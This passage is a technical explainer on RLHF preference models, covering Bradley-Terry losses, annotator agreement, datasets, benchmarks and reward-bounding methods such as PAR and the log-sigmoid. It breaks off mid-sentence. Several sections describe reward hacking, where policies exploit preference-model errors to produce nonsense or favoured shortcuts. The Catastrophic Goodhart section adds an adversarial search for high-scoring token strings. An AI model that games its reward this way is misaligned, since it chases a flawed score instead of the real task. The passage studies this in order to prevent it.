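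A penalty on score size adds a term such as $\lambda\,(r_w^2+r_l^2)$ to the loss, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the two raw scores. With $\lambda=0.01$ and no other pairs affecting the scores, the best margin is about 3.4. The penalty also discourages large prompt offsets. Like smoothing, it guarantees a finite margin, but the margin may be wrong because the correct $\lambda$ depends on how much people disagree.

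Centring corrects the offset but doesn't change the margin, so it doesn't fix overconfidence. One version penalises $(r_w+r_l)^2$, which moves scores of 1.2 and 0.4 towards 0.4 and −0.4, keeping the margin at 0.8. Centring also doesn't make scores fully comparable across prompts, because a pair of excellent completions and a pair of terrible ones are both centred on zero.

### Ratings and order-only objectives

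Instead of comparing completions, people can rate each one. Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5 and training maps it to the range from 0 to 1, so that a 4 becomes a target of $t=0.75$. A model with a sigmoid output can fit the target with a squared error:

$$L=(\sigma(s)-t)^2,\qquad \frac{dL}{ds}=2\,(\sigma(s)-t)\,\sigma(s)\,(1-\sigma(s))$$

where $s$ is the raw score. The best raw score for this completion is $\log(0.75/0.25)=1.10$, and a larger one increases the loss. The scale also has a fixed meaning, because a 4 is a 4 on every prompt.

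This method has two drawbacks. First, the factor $\sigma(s)(1-\sigma(s))$ nearly vanishes when the output is close to 0 or 1, so training corrects confident mistakes slowly. At $s=-5$ with a target of 1, the gradient has size 0.013, whereas a logarithmic loss would give 0.99. Second, raters must use the scale in the same way. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) decided against ratings for this reason in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a report on a family of open preference models from the company Skywork AI. They considered it impractical to hold human annotators and language models to the same standard, although scoring completions individually had worked better elsewhere.

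Sun and colleagues argue that the Bradley-Terry loss is stricter than necessary, because a preference model only has to put completions in the right order, and any increasing transformation of the true values does that. They instead label every preferred completion 1 and every rejected one 0, train an ordinary classifier on individual completions rather than on pairs, and use the classifier's raw score as the reward.

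A study of more than 12,000 runs compared classifiers with Bradley-Terry models, using simulated annotators whose error rates ranged from 5% to 38%. The classifiers usually selected better completions, and their performance fell less when the labels were noisy. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels are usually noisier than that, which favours the classifiers. All the models were small and used fixed text representations, so the result may not carry over to a cross-encoder trained end to end.

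The argument from order also fits best-of-N sampling better than reinforcement learning. Picking the highest of 500 scores depends only on their order. Under a KL penalty, the differences between scores also matter, because the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds between two completions by $e^{m/\beta}$, where $m$ is the margin between their scores and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. With $\beta=0.4$, a margin of 0.8 changes the odds by a factor of 7.4. Doubling all the scores preserves their order but raises the factor to 55.

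*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats a completion's quality as a probability distribution rather than a single number, and derives the Bradley-Terry formula as a special case. It is doubtful that such changes help much. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared preference models built from the same 27-billion-parameter language model and found that the versions with modified losses had lower average scores than the original. They limit the claim to that one family, but the result is a reason to examine the data before the loss.

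### Who compares, and how often they agree

*The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) studied about 65,000 human judgements of summaries that OpenAI had collected from researchers and paid crowd workers. On one pair of summaries, about planning a road trip, 22 people split 11 to 11. On another pair, where one summary left out that the married man was separated from his wife, all 22 chose the same summary.

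According to the original study, which Gooding and Mansoor summarise, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest. Overall they agreed on 72%, and taking the majority of three votes raised this to 77%. Agreement reached about 95% when the researchers discussed the comparisons, so some of the disagreement came from haste or missed details rather than taste.

Disagreement between annotators limits any model's measured accuracy. Two annotators agree on 72% of pairs in this dataset, so the ceiling is between 72% and 83% if the annotators are interchangeable. The ceiling is 72% if everyone agrees on 44% of the pairs and splits evenly on the rest, because a perfect model would then match a single vote $0.44+0.56/2=72\%$ of the time, as often as two people agree. It is 83% if every pair splits people 83 to 17. Two people would still agree on 72% of pairs, since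 $0.83^2+0.17^2=0.72$, but a perfect model would match 83% of votes.

Discarding every disputed pair would be a mistake. Gooding and Mansoor trained a 13-billion-parameter model on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each. Accuracy was clearly worst with the lowest-agreement set. It was best with a set that covered the full range of agreement, which beat even the highest-agreement set. Their explanation is that unanimous pairs tend to have obvious differences, from which a model learns only superficial things. With 2,000 comparisons per set, though, the ranking of the better sets is less certain than the poor result from the lowest-agreement set.

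Language models now write many of the labels because they are cheap and consistent, but they also have biases that recur across the labels. The EvalForge model was trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. Its developer reports that the model favours long, elaborate answers whether or not they are correct.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured what different kinds of annotation add. Starting from a preference model with an average benchmark score of 71.0, they had people check further pairs under three conditions:

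| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two completions | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also notes by a language model on the task and what to look for | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

In a separate test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, and showing those models similar examples with human labels added a further 0.9. People who only read the two completions added little, and the large gain came when they could also check facts and run code, so the usual contrast between human and AI labels is incomplete.

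### Two large datasets

For the final Skywork models, Liu, Zeng and colleagues gathered 40 million comparisons from public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, they trained a preference model and found the human-checked pairs it ranked wrongly. They then retrieved similar pairs and had language models label them, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. Eight rounds of this produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, they automatically kept pairs whose existing labels matched the preference model's ranking, and sent most of the others to the language models.

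Curation seems to have mattered more than quantity. In an early version of the pipeline, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough to beat the previous best open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the 70-billion-parameter model. Keeping pairs whose labels match a model's existing predictions can preserve that model's mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues added a check against a second model trained only on human-verified pairs, which should help with errors the two models do not share.

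In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used votes from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, instead of paid annotators. They paired answers to the same question and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. This gave 15 million pairs, on which they trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for one epoch. As the data grew, the loss fell steadily on tests where one completion had a planted flaw, such as a factual error or an irrelevant answer. On questions with a verifiable answer, mainly the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preference showed no clear trend at any model size.

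Wang and colleagues attribute the flat result to style, because their models became more neutral about length and formatting while some of the tests still favoured particular styles. Disagreement among the people making the comparisons is probably another cause. When they split 70 to 30, a model that predicts the split exactly still has a loss of 0.61, which more data cannot lower.

The model's accuracy depended heavily on which site the votes came from. With 800,000 pairs from each site and the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, accuracy on the original RewardBench was 84% for StackExchange, 77% for Reddit and 69% for Quora. Training on StackExchange's mathematics board alone gave 83%, although most of the test is unrelated to mathematics.

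### A small cross-encoder in practice

OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model shows what the method achieves with a small bidirectional encoder and public data. It trained on four datasets: comparisons of answers from WebGPT, an OpenAI system that used a web browser; OpenAI's summary comparisons; Anthropic's conversations; and the synthetic pairs that it ranks almost perfectly. OpenAssistant trained several encoders on the same mixture and reports these accuracies on held-out human comparisons, in per cent:

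| Model | WebGPT | Summaries | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 59.1 | 66.8 | 54.5 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, first version | 61.1 | 72.2 | 55.6 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large, second version | 61.6 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxlarge | 58.7 | 73.3 | 66.7 |

The second version is the one in common use. Its 71.5% accuracy on summaries is close to the lower end of the possible range for the ceiling, so there may be little left to gain on that dataset. The Anthropic results are more worrying because the two versions of the large model differ by nearly 14 points there, despite having the same architecture and almost equal accuracy on the other two datasets. The first version did barely better than chance on the Anthropic data, even though it had trained on it. OpenAssistant does not explain the change.

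These accuracies apply only to text like the training data. The EvalForge developer fine-tuned a smaller DeBERTa, with 184 million parameters, on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. This model ranked 70.3% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, compared with 60.1% for OpenAssistant's model, which had never seen that dataset. But on RewardBench 2, a harder and more general test, the smaller model averaged 25.3, below OpenAssistant's 32.0. This is one person's unreviewed work, but the developer ran the benchmark's official code and published a result unfavorable to their own model.

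### How developers evaluate preference models

The original benchmark, *RewardBench* (2024), covers chat, reasoning and safety. By 2025 the best models scored above 95%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that improvements from about 80% to above 90% did not reliably carry over to other tests, and that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or very similar training data. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with poorer results after reinforcement learning.

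RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users. Five of its six domains cover factual accuracy, following precise instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic. In these, the model must pick the one good completion out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain, Ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A model does well on Ties if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the spread among the correct answers.

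Models typically score about 20 points lower on this version of the benchmark than on the first. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork model led the 2025 results with 84.1, but scored only 66 on precise instructions. The benchmark was still in use in June 2026, when *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested language-model judges on it without the Ties questions.

Small encoders score poorly, but only partly because of their size. OpenAssistant's encoder, with 435 million parameters, scored 32.0. Skywork's smallest model, a left-to-right network, is not much larger at 0.6 billion parameters, yet it scored 61.3. Skywork's model also began from a newer starting model and was trained on millions more comparisons, so the gap is little evidence about the effect of attention direction.

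Malik and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores predict how well preference models work in use. They had 113 preference models choose the best of 16 completions on seven standard tests, and the correlation between benchmark score and results was 0.87. The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning, where they used 17 preference models as rewards in PPO, always starting from the same policy. Very poor preference models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good ones. Some of the highest-scoring preference models did much worse because they came from a different starting model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top model's recipe to their own starting model instead of downloading the finished preference model.

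### Why accuracy predicts training results poorly

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer a partial explanation. Accuracy measures how often the margin has the right sign. A policy update also depends on how far apart the scores are for the completions that the policy is likely to write. Razin and colleagues measure this with the reward variance, the average squared distance of a completion's score from the policy's mean score on that prompt.

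Suppose the policy writes four completions, listed from worst to best. One preference model scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, so its accuracy is 100% and the variance of its scores is 0.000125. Another scores them 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9. It gets one of the six pairs wrong, but its variance is about 650 times as large. The first model gives good and bad completions nearly the same score, so the policy has little to learn from.

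Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance at the start of training. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises by a factor of 10. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate preference model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't solve this, and their experiments put every model on the same overall scale. Training is slow when the model gives similar scores to the texts this policy writes, even if it separates other texts well.

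In their main experiment, a large preference model stood in for human judgement. They trained five smaller ones on different mixtures of the policy's own completions and completions from elsewhere, and built another that ranked perfectly but had low variance. They then used each one, and the stand-in itself, to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy. The perfect ranker improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one epoch, the correlations with the improvement in true reward were as follows:

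| Property of the preference model | Correlation with improvement |
|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own completions | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other completions | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy averaged | 0.94 |

The negative correlations come from a handful of models, including one designed to be accurate and unhelpful, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. Razin and colleagues caution that the relationship can differ with other models. Accuracy also matters more as training continues, because a policy that follows an inaccurate score for long enough can get worse. Among four public preference models they tested, the one with the highest variance had the fastest-rising score during training, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match.

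The variance of the scores depends on the policy as well as the preference model, so the best preference model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. This may be why Malik and colleagues saw strong preference models fail with a policy of different origin, though they did not measure variance. A developer can test for the problem cheaply before training by sampling several completions per prompt from the policy and having people compare some of them. The developer can then check how often the preference model agrees with those people and how widely its scores differ.

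## Bounding the score before it is used as a reward

A policy learns slowly when all its completions get similar scores, but a few very large scores also cause problems. The Bradley-Terry loss sets no upper limit on the raw score, and a policy in training can reach scores well above those of the completions that people compared. Developers can pass the score through a function that limits it before using it in the policy update.

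### What extreme scores do to PPO

In PPO, the preference score is usually given as a reward at the last token, and every token also receives a KL penalty. The return $G_t$ at token $t$ is the sum of all rewards from that token onwards, with later ones slightly discounted. The critic predicts this return as $V_t$ and learns by minimizing the squared error $(V_t-G_t)^2$.

Suppose four completions of the same prompt have raw scores of −2, 0, 3 and 12. If we ignore the KL penalties and the discount, the returns have a mean of 3.25 and a variance of 28.7. Before the first token, the critic's only input is the prompt, so its best prediction is 3.25 for all four. The squared errors are then 27.6, 10.6, 0.1 and 76.6, and the completion that scored 12 accounts for two thirds of the total. The critic's update mainly fits that one completion, though the next batch may contain nothing like it.

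The critic's errors carry over into the advantages. If the critic has shifted to predicting 6, the completion that scored 3 gets an advantage of −3, and PPO makes it less likely even though it beat two of the other three. PPO's clipping does not prevent this, because it limits how much a token's probability changes, not the size of the advantage.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) hypothesize in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* that PPO becomes unstable because large rewards spread out the returns, the critic fits them badly, and inflated advantages make the policy updates too aggressive. In their runs, the critic's loss was lower and steadier with a bounded reward. However, their code also rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of one, which should limit the overall size of the updates. If the critic's prediction were 3.25, the four rescaled advantages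 would be −0.98, −0.61, −0.05 and 1.63. The updates would still be distorted, because the completion that scored 3 would get almost no encouragement compared with the one that scored 12.

Fu and colleagues also prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. They used $\gamma=0.999$, which gives a limit of one million, too loose to explain anything. A simpler and more useful fact is that a quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25. A preference score bounded in this way can therefore contribute at most 0.25, compared with 28.7 in the example.

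### Eight formulas applied to the same scores

The table applies eight common formulas to the four scores. In training, clipping, min-max and standardization use running statistics (the mean $\mu$, the standard deviation $s$, the minimum and the maximum), but here these are computed from the four scores alone. The last two formulas also need a reference score $r_{\text{ref}}$ for the prompt. Suppose the starting model's completions have a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The log-sigmoid uses their 85th percentile as the reference, which is about 3. Preference As Reward (PAR) uses the score of a sampled completion, which the example takes to be 1.

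| Method | Formula | −2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | $\sigma(r)$ | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Tanh | $\tanh(r)$ | −0.96 | 0 | 0.995 | 1.00 |
| Fixed ceiling of 5 | $\min(r,5)$ | −2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Clipping to a running range | $r$ limited to $[\mu-s,\ \mu+s]$ | −2 | 0 | 3 | 8.61 |
| Min-max | $(r-r_{\min})/(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$ | 0 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 1 |
| Mean and standard deviation | $(r-\mu)/s$ | −0.98 | −0.61 | −0.05 | 1.63 |
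| Log-sigmoid after centring | $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | −5.01 | −3.05 | −0.69 | −0.0001 |
| PAR | $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

Tanh is a sigmoid made twice as steep and stretched to run from −1 to 1. It leaves a gap of 0.005 between the scores of 3 and 12, compared with 0.05 for the plain sigmoid and 0.12 for PAR. Min-max instead leaves a large gap between the score of 12 and the other three, which end up close together near the bottom of the range.

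Only the sigmoid, tanh and PAR have fixed upper and lower limits. The fixed ceiling doesn't limit low rewards, so a completion that scores −50 still gets a reward of −50. The log-sigmoid can't exceed 0, but it is almost linear far below the reference, so a completion 20 points below it gets about −20. Standardization has no limit in either direction, so a score ten standard deviations above the mean becomes a reward of 10.

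Clipping and min-max both limit the score at any given moment, but the limits move with the policy. If the policy's scores later average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, the clipping range runs from 8 to 12, and a score of 12, which clipping once cut to 8.61, now passes unchanged. With min-max, a new maximum of 30 would lower the reward for a score of 12 from 1 to 0.44. The reward stays between 0 and 1, but the critic has to predict a reward whose relation to the score keeps changing.

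Limits can instead come from the starting model, which doesn't change during training. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) draws several completions of each prompt from the starting model and bases the limit on the gap between their highest and lowest scores. If they all score about the same, the limit is tight, so the method cannot magnify tiny differences. The paper applies this when steering a finished model's output, but the same calculation would work in PPO.

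*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) replaces the raw score with a rank. It samples 100 completions per prompt from the starting model and rewards a new completion with the share of them it outscores, counting ties as half. Since this reward depends only on order, doubling every raw score leaves it unchanged. PAR is less robust to such rescaling. If an overtrained preference model doubled its margins, the PAR reward for the score of 3 would rise from 0.88 to 0.98, even though the new score would contain no more information about the completion.

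With ranks, any completion that beats all 100 samples gets exactly 1, however much better it is, and the estimated share can be off by up to about 0.14 at the 95% confidence level. Using PPO, Balashankar and colleagues got higher win rates at a given KL divergence than the methods they compared against on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, and about the same win rates on summaries.

### The reference completion

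Bounding without centring works badly because the raw score has no fixed zero. If the completions of one prompt all score between 8 and 9, the plain sigmoid turns them into rewards between 0.9997 and 0.9999, and the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. Subtracting a reference score of 8 before applying the sigmoid gives rewards between 0.50 and 0.73.

In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) tested the two steps separately on a helpfulness task. Centring alone made no difference, since subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change which policy is best. The log-sigmoid alone, with a reference of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw score, and only the two steps together did better. Fu and colleagues also found that centred versions of sigmoid-like functions beat uncentred ones.

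Under the Bradley-Terry model, the PAR reward $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability that a person would prefer the policy's completion to the reference completion. The policy begins training as a copy of the starting model, so if the reference also comes from that model, the centred scores start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest. By default, Fu and colleagues average the reward over ten reference completions, though a single one worked about as well.

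If the reference scores far higher than the completions, PAR gives them all nearly the same reward. With a reference score of 12, for example, completions that scored −2, 0 and 3 would get rewards of about 0.0001 or less. The log-sigmoid separates them better because it keeps its slope below the reference. If the reference scores far lower than the completions, both formulas put every reward near the upper limit.

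The reference can also come from outside the starting model. For harmlessness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, they trained small predictors of the mean and standard deviation of the starting model's scores on each prompt, then used those predictions to calculate the 85th percentile as the reference. *PCTD* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to break a user's request into subtasks and uses a human-written breakdown as the reference. A human reference sets a higher standard, but someone has to write one for every training prompt.

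A developer who uses PAR with SentenceTransformers has to turn off the library's default sigmoid by setting the activation function to the identity. Otherwise the scores go through a sigmoid twice, which would confine all rewards to between 0.27 and 0.73. The four example scores would become 0.35, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.57.

### The Preference As Reward experiments

Fu and colleagues compared PAR with seven other remedies and with the raw score. The policy and the preference model started from Gemma2-2B, a small language model from Google. They trained the preference model, a left-to-right network with a scalar head, for one epoch on about 33,000 filtered comparisons from UltraFeedback, and it ranked about 70% of test pairs correctly. They then ran PPO for one epoch with a KL weight of 0.005.

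The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged each policy's answers to two standard sets of prompts, AlpacaEval 2.0 and MT-Bench. On AlpacaEval 2.0, it compared them with the starting model's answers, and the win rates below are corrected for length. On MT-Bench, it scored answers out of 10 in a two-turn conversation.

| Reward | Win rate against starting model (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
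| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Clipping to a running range | 0.0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 0.0 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Log-sigmoid after centring | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Min-max | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Preference model with a penalty on score size | 0.0 | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Preference model with a separate output for length | 0.0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |
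| Average of five preference models' weights | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |

A win rate of 0.1% means that the policy had broken down. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, it produced a nearly meaningless string of technical and aerospace words. Clipping and standardization, which have moving limits or none, failed just as completely. But min-max also has moving limits and came second, so fixed limits can't be the whole explanation.

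Scale may be part of the explanation. Every method used the same KL weight, but raw scores can differ by 10 or more between completions, while PAR rewards differ by at most 1. Shrinking the reward has the same effect on the objective as raising the KL weight. When Fu and colleagues raised the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 with the raw score, the preference model's scores fell and the win rate improved, which fits this explanation. A lower fixed ceiling on the score had a similar effect. However, standardized rewards are also small, and they failed. Standardization keeps stretching the rewards back to the same spread, even when the remaining differences between completions are mostly noise.

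Wang, Nagpal and colleagues dealt with the scale problem by training policies at many KL weights and comparing those that had moved equally far from the starting model. Their preference model was a T5 network with 220 million parameters, the policy was a small PaLM 2 model, and the prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The centred log-sigmoid beat the raw score at every distance. Its policies also relied less on two shortcuts that the preference model scored highly, formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional. These results are cleaner evidence for saturating rewards than the PAR table, in which the policy trained with the log-sigmoid came out slightly below the starting model. Fu and colleagues tested the log-sigmoid at a single KL weight, and its lack of a lower limit may have made the critic harder to train.

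The PAR table also compares policies at a fixed time, the end of one epoch. Training on the raw score improved the policy at first and then ruined it, so a developer who stopped early would have had a usable model. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve a run's best checkpoint, and they see its main benefit as a longer period in which it is safe to stop. When they extended training to two epochs, the win rates of min-max and weight averaging fell, while PAR's stayed high.

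They also tested a steeper sigmoid shifted to the right, $\sigma(3(r-r_{\text{ref}}-3))$, which has a slope of only about 0.0004 where training starts, compared with 0.25 for PAR. The policy improved slowly at first, then crossed the steep part of the curve and began to exploit the preference model. They conclude that a reward should rise quickly at first and then level off gradually.

Levelling off the reward helps because high scores are less reliable. The preference model's predicted probability that the policy's answer beat the reference matched DeepSeek-V3's verdicts fairly well up to about 0.8, but poorly above that. PAR still rewards the policy for going above 0.8. At that point the reward's slope is 0.16, about two thirds of its maximum, and it only becomes very small at margins of 4 or more.

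In a second set of experiments, Fu and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness data, four starting models and another judge, GPT-5-nano. PPO with the raw score collapsed on Gemma2-9B, where the win rate fell to zero, and on Llama3.1-8B, while PAR remained stable on both. On Qwen3-4B-Base, neither reward caused a collapse. Two of the researchers judged 200 of the comparisons and agreed with GPT-5-nano on about 75%, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

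The effect was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic to destabilize and already rescales the rewards within each group. On Llama3.1-8B, the win rate with the raw score fell from about 68% to 52% during training, while the PAR run ended near 62%. On Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 84% to PAR's 81%. This supports the idea that much of PAR's benefit under PPO comes from a more stable critic, though the Llama result suggests that some of it has another source.

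### What the KL penalty adds to a bounded reward

A bounded reward also limits how far the policy can move in theory. For one prompt, let $u(y)$ be the reward after any transformation. The objective is

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y)-\beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

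where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $u(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$. For any two completions,

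$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(u(y_1)-u(y_2))/\beta}$$

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the difference in the exponent is at most 1. Training to the optimum can then change the ratio of two completions' probabilities by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Because $Z$ is at least 1, the probability of any single completion, or of a whole class of completions, can also grow by at most this factor. The raw score gives no such guarantee at any KL weight, since the difference can be as large as the preference model allows.

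| KL weight $\beta$ | Largest possible factor |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.1 | 22,026 |
| 0.005 | about $10^{87}$ |
| 0.001 | about $10^{434}$ |

Suppose the starting model produces a certain kind of bad completion once in 10,000 answers. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal policy produces it at most 7.4 times in 10,000, however much the preference model overrates it. With $\beta=0.1$, the limit is above 100%, so it would allow every answer to be bad. With $\beta=0.001$, the limit rules out nothing that could matter in practice.

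Fu and colleagues used 0.005, so this guarantee can't be why PAR worked for them. It more likely worked because PPO makes a finite number of small updates and normally stops well short of the optimum. A reward that has levelled off gives those updates little signal to follow.

The log-sigmoid also comes from the formula for the optimum. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues call a completion good if a person would prefer it to the reference. With $\beta=1$, they want the policy to produce each completion in proportion to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, its probability under the starting model, times the probability that it is good. The optimum multiplies $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ by $e^{u(y)}$, so $u$ has to be the logarithm of the probability that the completion is good, $\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$.

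They illustrate the difference with two completions that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would barely notice the difference between them. With the raw score as the reward, the optimal policy multiplies the odds in favour of the second completion by about 10. With the log-sigmoid, it multiplies them by 1.01.

### Heavy-tailed errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that whether a KL penalty restrains the policy when the reward is unbounded depends on how the errors in the reward are distributed, even though the penalty grows as the policy moves further from the starting model. The paper writes the score as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true quality and $X$ is the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. If the score is heavy-tailed under the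 starting model, then for any target score and any KL limit above zero, some policy reaches the target on average while staying within the limit.

The proof takes completions that score above a threshold $t$ and raises their total probability to $c/t$, where $c$ is a constant. Suppose a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and let $c=10$.

| Threshold | Original probability | New probability | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
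|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $10^{-9}$ | 0.01 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | $10^{-18}$ | 0.00001 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score by a fixed amount by producing a few more completions that score above a high threshold. As the threshold rises, the policy needs fewer of these completions for the same gain, and the KL penalty falls towards zero. If the extreme scores are errors, quality doesn't improve, because nearly all the policy's completions are the same as before. This can't happen when scores are normally distributed, because the normal distribution has a light tail. If its standard deviation is 1, raising the average by 10 requires a KL divergence of at least 50.

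Bounding the reward prevents the failure. If the reward is between 0 and 1, producing a bad completion 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average. Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses the Rényi divergence, which averages a power of the probability ratio instead of its logarithm. It proves that the average reward then stays finite at a given divergence for a class of distributions that includes some heavy-tailed ones. In the example above, one version of the Rényi divergence is about 11.5 for the first row and 18.4 for the second, so the penalty rises with the threshold.

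The scores of real preference models seem to have light tails. Kwa and colleagues tested two left-to-right models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the OpenAssistant model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, while Starling's were ambiguous. On 16,000 sequences written by Llama 7B-chat, which are closer to what a policy would produce, Starling's scores also looked roughly normal.

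They also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a method developed for attacking language models, since random samples reveal little about extreme scores. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own text. It was so improbable that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, while the policy's average score would rise by only about 0.02. Any ordinary KL penalty would outweigh that gain.

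Kwa and colleagues could not search every possible sequence, and light-tailed scores make light-tailed errors likely but not certain. Still, heavy tails are probably not the main reason that policies exploit preference models, since policies do so even when the tails look light. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. Their theorem that weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit applies only when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet selecting for very high scores does not improve true quality.

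Bounding can also do harm when the true value has a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, which would learn to ignore huge gains and losses if its reward were bounded. This matters less in ordinary conversation, where people rarely consider one good answer a thousand times better than another.

### The ranking stays the same

Every formula in the table increases with the raw score, at least until it reaches a limit. This includes PAR and the log-sigmoid, because the reference score is constant for a single prompt, and it remains true when averaging over several references. Balashankar and colleagues prove the same for their rank-based reward. If the preference model scores $y_1$ above $y_2$, no transformation of this kind can rank $y_2$ above $y_1$.

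Suppose the completion that scored 12 is really nonsense and the one that scored 3 is the best of the four. If the starting model is equally likely to produce either, the optimal policies favour the nonsense by these factors:

| KL weight | Raw score | PAR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,103 | 1.13 |
| 0.1 | about $10^{39}$ | 3.3 |
| 0.005 | about $10^{782}$ | about $2\times10^{10}$ |

PAR greatly reduces the harm from the mistake when the KL weight is high, but the nonsense is still preferred in every row. With a hard limit of 2, both completions would get a reward of 2, so the reward would no longer favour the nonsense. It would also no longer favour the better of two completions that both deserve more than 2.

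Bounding can, however, change which of two policies gets the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always produces completions that score 3, and another produces −2 half the time and 12 the other half. The second policy has the higher average raw score (5 compared with 3), but the first has the higher average under PAR (0.88 compared with 0.52). A bounded reward favours policies that score reliably well over those that occasionally score very high, which is useful if the very high scores are mostly errors. Bounding can't correct the order of two completions of the same prompt, because that requires information from outside the score, such as a second preference model or a program that checks the answer.

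## Combining the preference score with other rewards and updating the policy

Developers usually bring in outside information by adding further terms to the reward. A typical total is

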